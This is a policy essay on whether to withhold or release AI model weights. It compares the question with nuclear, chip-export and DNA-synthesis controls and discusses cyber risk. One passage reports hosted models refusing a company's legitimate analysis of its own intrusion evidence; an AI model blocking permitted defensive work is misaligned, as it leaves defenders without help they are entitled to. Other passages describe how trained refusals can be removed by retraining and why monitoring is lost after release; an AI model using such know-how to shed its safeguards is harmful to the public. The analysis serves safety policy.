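The main variable is how quickly each group can obtain an adequate substitute. Commey writes this as a rate per year, λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years. A group's λ is the sum of the rates for all its routes, including theft, distillation, its own research and other companies' releases. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the AI model is worth q to a group that has it, releasing it adds an expected q × e^(−λt) at that date, because release helps only groups that would otherwise still lack a substitute.

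If sophisticated adversaries find substitutes for an AI model faster than defenders do, withholding the model gives the adversaries a temporary advantage. If the model is also equally useful to both groups, releasing it helps defenders more. Commey's illustrative rates of finding a substitute are 0.95 per year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. At those rates, an adversary has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after one year, and a defender has a 50% chance.

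The laboratory may still have reason to withhold its model, because opportunistic adversaries may have no other way to get its capabilities, so release gives them nearly its full value. Commey also counts the harm from copies that nobody can recall, and the benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, releasing the weights with safeguards did best in 44%, giving defenders a head start in 31%, offering hosted access in 18% and releasing the weights nearly unrestricted in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges of assumptions Commey chose. Hosted access did best in 32% of cases with wider ranges and in 8% with narrower ones.

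The argument for release depends on adversaries finding substitutes faster than defenders. Commey shows that if defenders find them faster, at a rate of 1.5 against 0.2 for adversaries, release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders. Nobody has measured either rate. A foreign intelligence agency probably finds a substitute before a small hospital does, but it is less likely to find one before a large software company, which can often use the hosted model from the first day and may not need a substitute.

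Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, which fits theft well but open-weight releases badly. When Moonshot publishes weights, both can download them on the same day. If most people get their substitute this way, withholding delays both groups by about the same amount, and any advantage goes to whoever puts the new model to use first.

### A head start in numbers

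The model also gives the chance that a head start works, meaning that defenders finish protecting themselves before adversaries find a substitute and before the laboratory releases the weights. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries have a rate of 4, so they need three months on average, about as long as Raschka's lag for the best open-weight model. Defenders have a rate of 0.5, so they need two years on average. The head start lasts one year.

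The first part of the formula is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the second is 1 − e^(−4.5), or 0.989. Their product, the success rate, is about 11%. When adversaries are this fast, speeding up defenders helps much more than extending the secrecy. Withholding the model forever would raise the chance of success to at most one in nine, but if defenders needed only a month on average, a rate of 12, the same one-year head start would work 75% of the time.

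The match with Raschka's figure is only suggestive because, as Commey points out, a lag between release dates doesn't measure how long a particular attacker needs to get a model and use it.

### Whether defenders use the time

A delay of a few months can still be useful. AISI describes the cyber lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. This argument works especially well for software because fixes last. If a closed model finds a flaw in January and everyone has installed the fix by April, an open-weight model that could find the same flaw in May comes too late for attackers to exploit it.

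But finding a flaw protects nobody until users receive the fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers in the meantime by showing them where the flaw is. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The model produced attacks for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

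The safeguards on hosted models can also slow defenders down. Commey describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated an intrusion into its systems in July 2026. Its staff first tried commercial hosted models, which refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack code. They finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own computers. This is a single incident, but it shows that hosted models can refuse to help even a paying customer during a security investigation.

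There is more evidence that defenders are busy than that they are succeeding. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, guessed that behind-the-scenes patching had accelerated after a wave of serious flaws came to light that October. He took a report that emergency responders were strained as a sign of "the system working", but it could equally mean that they were falling behind. In July the White House had announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that passes AI-assisted findings about software flaws to the organisations that need to fix them. The White House said Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking flaws but, as Commey notes, gave no figures for how quickly anyone repaired them.

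Researchers could get better evidence by tracking particular flaws over time. For each flaw that closed models found in a given month, they could record when a tested fix became available and what share of affected machines had installed it by the day an open-weight model could find the same flaw. If most machines already had the fix by then, defenders had used the delay. To credit withholding the weights, researchers would also need to know that attackers had not obtained an equivalent model earlier, and that defenders would not have patched as fast if the weights had been public from the start.

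Commey would also measure how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work and how long it takes to get permission. The results should be broken down by type of organisation, because attackers can target whichever organisations patch last, and an average could look reassuring even if small hospitals and town councils remained exposed.

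## Whether control of materials does the work credited to secrecy

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, more than 80 years after the first test. The difficulty of getting the materials may explain this better than secrecy does. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium as well as a design, and both materials are expensive to make and fairly hard to hide. Most countries might have gone without the bomb even if every design had leaked. If so, nuclear secrecy is a weak precedent for AI model weights, which need only computers to run.

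### How governments keep track of fissile material

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that uranium bombs use. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes enrichment as the main barrier to making uranium for weapons, because the isotopes have very similar properties, which makes separating them difficult and expensive. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a country has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from the used fuel.

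Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In 2024 the IAEA applied these checks, called safeguards, in 190 states and reached conclusions about 175.

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors try to visit each site often enough that they would notice if anyone diverted that much between visits.

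Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, sets out to correct the common mistake of treating a significant quantity as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Energy Department, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it could hardly afford. The IAEA's figures are therefore partly a budget compromise, and Moore thinks the system arguably has a gap if someone could build a weapon from less.

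Safeguards also depend on inspectors' access. In the early 1990s, inspectors learned that some states with full safeguards agreements had undeclared nuclear material and sites. The IAEA had been concentrating on declared material, and in 1997 it adopted a model protocol that gave inspectors more information and wider access in states that accepted it. A government can still keep inspectors out. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, but in July 2025 it had to remind Iran that a check of its declared stock was overdue.

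Supplier countries add a second layer of control. Since 1974 a group of them, the Zangger Committee, has published a list of nuclear materials and equipment that its members export only if the buyer accepts safeguards on the material involved. India tested a nuclear device that year, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines also cover dual-use equipment, software and "related technology", so even the rules on materials include some control of knowledge.

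US law has let private companies own fissile material since 1964, generally under a federal licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires more security for larger amounts. Its top category, described in its *Safeguard Categories of SNM*, starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The NRC set these thresholds well below the IAEA's because thieves might steal from more than one site.

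A physicist can work on bomb designs for years without any of these inspectors noticing, but that should matter little if material is the real barrier.

### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began testing how much protection came from keeping weapon designs secret. It asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a "credible nuclear weapon" from published sources. Officials worried that an unnamed "Nth country" would join the nuclear powers, so the project became known as the Nth Country Experiment. The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has released about it.

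Neither physicist had worked on weapons. They could use open literature and the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid classified information. A committee followed their progress and communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody's reaction could give away an answer. They still needed security clearances, because anything useful they designed would be classified as soon as they created it.

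Robert Selden joined in 1965 and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists worked part-time, and the project took three years instead of the one Livermore had expected. They finished the design in late 1966 and tested it on paper in April 1967. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, told them the design would have produced an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

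The physicists also estimated their imaginary country's costs, the largest of which was plutonium. A reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. The design had taken about three person-years. If these figures are even roughly right, keeping the design secret would have done very little to stop a country from building a bomb, since one that could afford the plutonium could easily have hired three physicists to design the weapon.

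There is some doubt about whether the design would have worked. The historian Wellerstein (2012) points out in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that officials removed nearly everything in the report that would settle the matter. In the surviving parts, two Livermore reviewers wrote that the physicists' confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted. The comparison with Hiroshima comes from a recollection decades later. Wellerstein suspects the yield would have been a few kilotons at most, and thinks it is unjustified to cite the experiment as evidence that bombs are easy to design.

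Documents released since then weaken this objection a little, because they suggest that the physicists were not the only ones who believed the design would work. In briefings to officials in 1967 and 1968, Frank treated the experiment's success as an unclassified fact, and a State Department notice called the design "workable". But nobody built the device, and "success" may mean only that experts found the design plausible.

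The experiment also gave the Nth country some advantages. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They worked inside a weapons laboratory, used its library, and reported some possible security leaks there. They had 20 years of published research, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the Manhattan Project's scientists did not. The result is therefore better evidence of how much secrecy mattered in 1967 than of how much it mattered in 1945.

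Frank told officials that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to pass on than facts on paper. A country with a stolen design would still have to learn to work with plutonium and explosives, and much of that skill comes from practice.

The Energy Department has continued to protect the design. When it released the reports, it withheld even the list of public sources the physicists had used. The National Security Archive, which usually presses for more disclosure, finds it hard to fault the department for giving design information special protection, although it considers fissile material the bigger barrier. The protection seems justified, because a design could greatly help someone who had stolen the material and had no time for a three-year design project.

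### What the Khan network sold

The Nth Country Experiment tested only the secrecy of weapon designs. Governments also keep secret how to make fissile material, and the strongest evidence that this secrecy matters is the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist.

In the early 1970s, Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium with gas centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which firms supplied the parts. Pakistan then bought much of what it needed from European companies, often items that no control list yet covered, and built an enrichment plant. Pakistan now knew how to make enriched uranium, which remained scarce for countries that did not.

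Fissile material is scarce partly because of secrecy. The American government and its allies put centrifuges under secrecy controls in 1960 because a country could hide a small centrifuge plant. When those secrets leaked, control of fissile material also weakened.

Khan later sold what he had learned. From the late 1980s, his network supplied centrifuge drawings, sample machines and components to Iran, and then to North Korea and Libya. Libya also received documents describing a weapon. The network had manufacturers and middlemen in several countries, and a factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for it.

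Customers needed both the designs and the parts, because drawings did not provide the special metals or precision machining, and parts were of little use without instructions and advice. In October 2003, American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying thousands of components to Libya. Two months later Libya gave up its weapons programme, having spent years and a great deal of money without getting a working enrichment plant. Libya had weak industry and few experts, so it might have failed even without the interception.

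For many years, supplier controls did not stop the network, because it moved its manufacturing to places where enforcement was weak. But physical parts were at least something governments could find. Investigators also found electronic centrifuge and weapon designs on network members' computers. Officials could seize the computers, but they could not be sure that no other copies remained.

Both sides are therefore partly right. By the 1960s, controlling material probably mattered much more than keeping a basic bomb design secret. But controls on material worked better while the knowledge of how to produce it was also restricted, and Pakistan evaded both kinds of restriction at once.

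### Computer chips and the November 2026 rule

AI's nearest equivalent to fissile material is the advanced chip. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips, which only a few companies can make. Running a model for millions of users also takes a large supply. Copying a model's weights takes only storage and an internet connection, so chip controls can limit who builds a powerful model but can't stop a finished one from spreading.

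The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but until recently a Chinese company could rent them in another country and use them over the internet. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Both renting and smuggling let a company train a model on chips it could not legally buy.

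The Commerce Department tried to close the rental route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers subsidiaries of those companies. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

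*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rates a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres linked to work as one count together, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting a big job between several buildings.

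A data centre that buys chips for permitted customers also needs a licence once it starts renting a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays, is exempt.

The bureau went further for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, requiring a licence for advanced chips generally, because it thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to end up elsewhere. American-owned buyers are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

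The bureau announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it was bringing controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. The rule also formally removed an unenforced export classification for model weights (discussed in the later section on controls over AI models). American policy has thus moved, at least for now, towards the nuclear approach of guarding the scarce input.

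The threshold of 12 million is a little like the IAEA's "significant quantity", in that both mark the point where officials start to worry. But the IAEA sends inspectors to count plutonium, whereas the chip rule relies mainly on exporters and data centres to investigate their own customers. A customer can hide behind a shell company, and the exporter needs a licence only if it knows, or has good reason to know, how the chips will be used. Governments also allow the sale of chips in huge numbers for ordinary business, which they have never done with plutonium.

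Another problem is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, as the quick progress of small models shows, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes slowly. A fixed computing threshold therefore allows more capable models every year unless officials keep lowering it, and each reduction would make it cover more ordinary customers.

### Chokepoints after the weights are public

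Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work if they apply at the right chokepoints. Hardware can be such a chokepoint even though the published file can't. Chip controls can then affect only what people do with the weights, and how much they help depends on the size of the model and how many copies someone wants to run.

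Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes open weights as available to anyone with the necessary computing power, including people who want to launch cyberattacks. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some models need specialised hardware but others are small enough for a personal device. The need for computing power excludes almost nobody from using these smaller models. One copy of a very large model probably needs a few dozen advanced chips at most, which is still far below the threshold of about 760.

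A shortage of chips therefore limits how many copies of a model someone can run, and how fast. This could matter a great deal in a cyberattack, where a group with 16 chips might search a few programs for flaws in the time that a government with 16,000 searches thousands. The shortage matters much less if the danger comes from a single answer, such as advice on making a pathogen, because one slow copy can produce it.

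Access to chips also limits who can train the next model, because a country that downloads today's weights still needs large amounts of computing power to train a much better one. Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. They could still slow a rival's training, but only until a developer with enough chips published an equally good model.

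The lesson of the Khan network also applies to AI models, but Khan's customers had to obtain both designs and parts, and governments could intervene at either point. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually already owns, or can rent, a computer that will run it. If the hardware is that common, only control of the weights can keep the model from that person.

### Biology and synthetic DNA

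Biology resembles AI more than it resembles nuclear weapons, because its dangerous material copies itself. A laboratory can grow a large stock of virus from a tiny sample, so inspectors have no equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium. Many dangerous microbes also live in nature. Anyone who wanted H5N1 in 2011 could have looked for it in infected poultry, whereas highly enriched uranium does not occur naturally.

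The expertise may also be getting less scarce. According to Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel's *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025), four leading AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2025 that their models frequently outperformed human experts in biology. If advice is easier to get, the remaining physical steps matter more, and buying synthetic DNA is one of the few that a government can watch.

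Companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. A supplier that screens orders compares the sequence with those of known dangerous agents and checks who the customer is. If it finds a match, it can ask why the customer wants the DNA and refuse to make it. Screening doesn't ban the research, since a vaccine researcher with a good reason can still get the DNA, and it doesn't restrict what anyone may read.

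The American purchasing rules of November 2026 give suppliers a commercial reason to screen, because federally funded universities are large customers. But the rules do not cover private buyers who use their own money, and a supplier abroad that never sells to American universities can ignore them.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA gives the most protection against agents that people can't collect from nature. Smallpox is the clearest case, since the only known stocks are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Someone without access to either would have to make the virus, and would probably need synthetic DNA to do it. If a virus circulates in animals, someone could collect a sample from the wild instead of ordering DNA. New sequences are also harder to recognise than known ones. Laboratories can buy machines that make DNA on the premises, so manufacturers would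 need to build screening into those too.

A badly designed control can also hinder the people preparing defences. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that export regulations meant to prevent bioweapons may be increasing the risk from them. Screening avoids some of this problem when suppliers can clear legitimate customers quickly, because it delays a single order and leaves scientists free to discuss the work with foreign colleagues.

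## What a released model gives its recipient

A virology paper, a bomb design and a file of model weights can all be dangerous to share, but they leave their recipients with very different amounts of work. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this "sufficiency". It ranges from publications that contain everything someone needs to cause harm to those that are useless without a large investment in resources and further knowledge.

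| The recipient must supply | Methods section of a virology paper | Bomb design | Weights file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Laboratory experience, including tricks that papers leave out | Engineers who can handle explosives and plutonium | Enough to install and run the software |
| Equipment | A containment laboratory and animals | A reactor or enrichment plant, and workshops | Computers with enough memory |
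| Material | A virus sample or synthetic DNA | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | None |
| Time (a rough guess) | Months or more | Years | Hours to days |

The weights file is a working product, whereas the paper and the design are instructions. This difference matters more for a cyberattack, where the model can do much of the work itself, than for a pathogen, where it can only give advice. That advice can replace some of the skill needed to make a pathogen, but the recipient would still need nearly everything else in the virology column.

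A language model can also produce output on almost any subject, whereas a paper describes a particular experiment. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) proposed adapting the biologists' categories of worrying research to AI, and warned that a model may have harmful uses that no existing test covers. A developer may therefore release weights without knowing everything the model can do.

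Shevlane and Dafoe think a publication most helps people who can use its findings but could not have discovered them themselves. In AI, a new idea mainly helps experts who had nearly thought of it, and code helps people who could not have written it. Weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model, which for the largest models is nearly everyone.

### Copying and running a large model

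If a model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up two bytes, the file is 2 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Since each byte is eight bits, copying the file over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about 4.4 hours. A connection ten times faster takes less than half an hour.

Running the model is harder because the chips need to hold the weights in their own memory to work at a useful speed. An Nvidia H200, an advanced AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Fifteen could just hold the file, and 16, or two standard servers, would leave about 250 gigabytes for the model's working memory.

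People have run an even larger model on that hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, stored compactly enough to fit in a 1.56-terabyte file. Soon after Moonshot released the weights in July 2026, a user reported on the company's Hugging Face page for the model that they had run it on 16 H200s. It was ready about 13 minutes after starting. It wrote about 17 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for one request, and about 147 per second in total for 54 simultaneous requests.

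This still took some skill. The first program the user tried ran out of memory, and the second needed two fixes. But the user posted the working settings and scripts, so the next person will find it easier.

Most people can't run the largest released models at home. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the Chinese news site IT Home, writes that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is far beyond a single machine with a consumer graphics card. According to Commey, Moonshot itself recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3. Commey concludes that for people without such equipment, a downloadable model is still far from usable.

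Renting chips makes it easier for a recipient to run a large model. At an assumed price of $4 per chip per hour, 16 chips would cost $64 an hour, which a criminal group could easily afford. Smaller models need much less hardware. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025. The larger runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes.

### What the holder of the weights can do

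A customer with hosted access can only send requests, and the developer decides how to respond. Someone who has the weights can train the model further, whether to teach it a hospital's terminology or to make it better at fraud. They can also remove its safeguards and use it without anyone watching.

Besides losing the power to withdraw the model, the developer can no longer update its safeguards as weaknesses emerge, as UK AISI points out.

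Losing the ability to monitor a model's use may matter as much as losing the ability to recall it. A company that hosts a model can notice a new kind of abuse and block it the next day. After an open release, the company will probably hear about the abuse from victims, if at all, and any fix will reach only people who choose to download the new version.

Nobody can recall published model weights or a scientific paper, but an AI developer gives up more control by publishing, because it could have offered hosted access to the model instead.

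### How well safeguards survive release

A released model starts with less protection than a hosted one, even if nobody tampers with it. The trained refusals are the only protection in the weights, so the recipient doesn't get the separate filters on questions and answers or the developer's control over accounts.

The refusals have not proved durable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted that existing safeguards had held up poorly against even a little hostile retraining. They instead removed hazardous biology from the training data, so that the model would never learn it. Their filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with earlier safeguards, and were no worse at unrelated tasks. The result is encouraging, but the models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for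 example through a search tool.

Commey notes that users can also probe and bypass the safeguards on hosted models, but that the developer can then repair them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports safety researchers' warnings that safeguards on open models lag behind those on closed ones.

Removable safeguards may still have some value. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove them, but thinks they can deter casual misuse. That probably depends on how easily a casual user can find a copy without them, since one skilled person can remove the safeguards and share the altered model.

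A cautious developer can therefore judge a model as if it had no safeguards. OpenAI did something like this with its 2025 open-weight models, retraining them to be harmful before releasing them. It reported that even the retrained version of the larger model did not reach the company's "High" threshold for biology or cyberattack. This kind of test is more informative than counting refusals, but it can only estimate what outsiders will later achieve with better methods and more money.

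### Filtering training data as a form of redaction

The government's advisers proposed redacting the H5N1 papers. To do the same with a model, a developer has to leave the dangerous material out of training. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in early November 2026, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more later-stage training, including practice on tasks from hundreds of fields. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that, by the company's account, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. For the public release, it removed both but kept the ordinary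 coding work.

The company then tested versions with and without the removals on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, the released version solved 81%, and the original Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. Developers rarely publish such a direct comparison of filtered and unfiltered versions. Filtering doubled the failure rate, but a model that solves four-fifths of the tasks is still a capable attack tool.

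AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company's principle of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The unfiltered Kimi would have beaten that score, but the released version fell just below it, so filtering seems to have kept the release from raising the level of cyber capability in freely available models.

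But Moonshot also justifies the release by comparing Kimi with closed models, and says Kimi trails some that the public has been able to use for at least three months. Those models are hosted, with refusals and monitoring. An attacker who can't get their full abilities gains something new from equally capable weights, even if the most capable models are no better than before. The standard also sets no upper limit on danger, because it allows open models to become more dangerous whenever closed ones do.

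Filtering worked much less well for Moonshot than for O'Brien and colleagues, perhaps partly because Moonshot applied it later in training. Kimi K3.1 Pro was built on a finished model, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its initial training. The subject probably matters too. Hazardous biology includes many specific facts that a model can't easily guess, while attacking software draws on the same skills as writing and debugging it. If that difference helps explain the results, filtering is a better form of redaction for biology than for hacking. The two experiments differ in so many ways that these explanations are only plausible.

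A redacted paper and a filtered model also share some weaknesses. A knowledgeable reader may work out what the paper leaves out, and someone with the model's weights and enough money can try to train the missing ability back in. Filtering can also hurt defenders, who use the removed ability to find flaws before attackers do. Moonshot could in principle offer the unfiltered version to vetted security teams through hosted access.

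### Using a model without receiving it

Hosted access makes weights easier to govern than a scientific method. Millions of people use AI models without having the weights, but a virologist can't use a method without learning it. The closest equivalent for the H5N1 papers would have been a trusted laboratory that kept the list of mutations secret and checked other laboratories' virus samples against it. But each result would have revealed a little of the list, much as a hosted model's answers can help a rival train a copy.

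A developer can also start with hosted access and release the weights later. By Commey's count, OpenAI published the largest version of its language model GPT-2 264 days after announcing it in 2019. Moonshot offered hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its American counterpart, describes the weights as still due for release. Government testers could therefore examine a dangerous ability before its release became irreversible, though 11 days is little time to act on their findings.

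Hosted access has drawbacks for legitimate users. The developer may see their data, charge more than they can pay, or refuse their work. Hugging Face met such refusals when it investigated the intrusion into its systems. It used an open-weight model instead, which also kept the evidence from reaching any outside company. Even so, Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready to run on one's own computers as a fallback.

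Commey suggests that such a fallback need not be public. A government could arrange for hospitals and power companies to hold a vetted model on their own systems, or developers could create an emergency mode for identified responders, with logs and later review. The first option, which resembles an export licence for named readers, would serve defenders well, but a dishonest employee at any recipient could copy the model in an afternoon.

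### The case for open release

Supporters of open weights, some of them influential, have serious reasons for accepting these risks. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes an open letter of July 2026 in which 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, urged Congress not to restrict open models prematurely. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because it sells the chips that run them, but that doesn't make the arguments wrong.

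One argument for releasing a model's weights is that outsiders can then examine it without the developer's permission, repeat each other's tests on exactly the same version, and inspect its internals. Anzen Research, an independent auditor, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in August 2026, published its test logs and offered the company a right of reply. Outsiders can also audit a hosted model, but the developer can change it between tests or close the auditor's account.

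Supporters also argue that openness helps defence. Moonshot says open weights let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A small charity with an obscure database could benefit, since it is unlikely to be on any company's list of trusted defenders, but it would also need someone who can run the model and fix the flaws it finds.

The commercial arguments are better supported. Meta has said that businesses want to customise models, keep sensitive data on their own computers and avoid dependence on one vendor. It also reported that developers could run its Llama 3.1 405B for about half the price of OpenAI's GPT-4o. American companies have used Chinese open models for similar reasons. According to Fortune (2026), the coding company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent, and the delivery company DoorDash uses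 Kimi for some lower-level work.

Independence is also partly a matter of security. A developer that can withdraw a dangerous model can also cut off a customer, and a foreign government might force it to do so. Commey describes an American national security memorandum of June 2026 that requires agencies to prevent vendors or adversaries from disabling or materially changing the AI systems their missions depend on. A government can want developers to be able to recall models from other users and still want nobody to be able to recall the models it uses itself.

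Hosted services also run short of capacity. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after Kimi K3's launch because it lacked computing power. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the model for the customers Moonshot could not take on.

### Attackers, defenders and the limits of the software analogy

Shevlane and Dafoe proposed an early framework for judging whether disclosing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. They were responding to the dispute over GPT-2. OpenAI had initially withheld the weights of the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics answered with arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker and later publish the flaw. They said malicious people would build their own models anyway, and defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's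 students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments relied on special features of software. A software maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically, and attackers might well have found the flaw themselves. Other dangers are harder to fix. Criminals had already used an AI-generated voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting familiar voices. Some viruses likewise have no vaccine. In the 1960s, a published centrifuge design would have helped India or Pakistan build a bomb, but not build better bunkers. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

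They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because each developer can say this truthfully while all of them together make the danger worse. They proposed asking instead what rule one would want the whole field to follow. Moonshot's principle does fairly well on this test. If every open developer stayed behind the closed models, defenders would always have some warning, though perhaps only a few months.

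Since 2020, attention has shifted towards models that attack software. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, software should be the easiest thing to defend. But releasing such a model differs from disclosing a flaw, because attackers can keep using the model to find other flaws after one is patched. Defenders can use it the same way, so the result depends on whether they fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

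Open models have made the search much cheaper for both sides. Commey cites UK AISI's July 2026 estimates for a long simulated attack on a computer network. At advertised prices, the attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates exclude staff and other costs on each side.

Nobody has yet measured whether attackers or defenders gain more from public weights. Commey lists the missing evidence, including how many attackers can act only because weights are public and how much protection the additional defenders provide.

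The case for withholding is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. A sensible policy might therefore allow the release of a model's cyber skills, at least after a delay, but not its ability to help design pathogens. But a weights file contains both, so unless filtering can reliably remove one and leave the other, the developer has to make a single decision about the whole file. That decision should probably be based on the model's most dangerous ability.

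## How export controls on AI models have worked in practice

The US government has twice used export controls to decide who may have a powerful AI model, while leaving companies free to build one. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set criteria in advance, but the government never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining what was wrong with them. Within hours, Anthropic shut both down for everyone.

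### A licence for secret weights

The Biden administration published the Diffusion Rule in its last week. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also put model weights on the Commerce Department's control list under the number 4E091 (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025).

The entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, 25,000 chips would need nearly four months to reach that threshold. Only a few companies could afford a training run that large in early 2025.

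The rule exempted all open-weight models, however much computing was used to train them. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one. So a company might need permission to send its secret weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them online.

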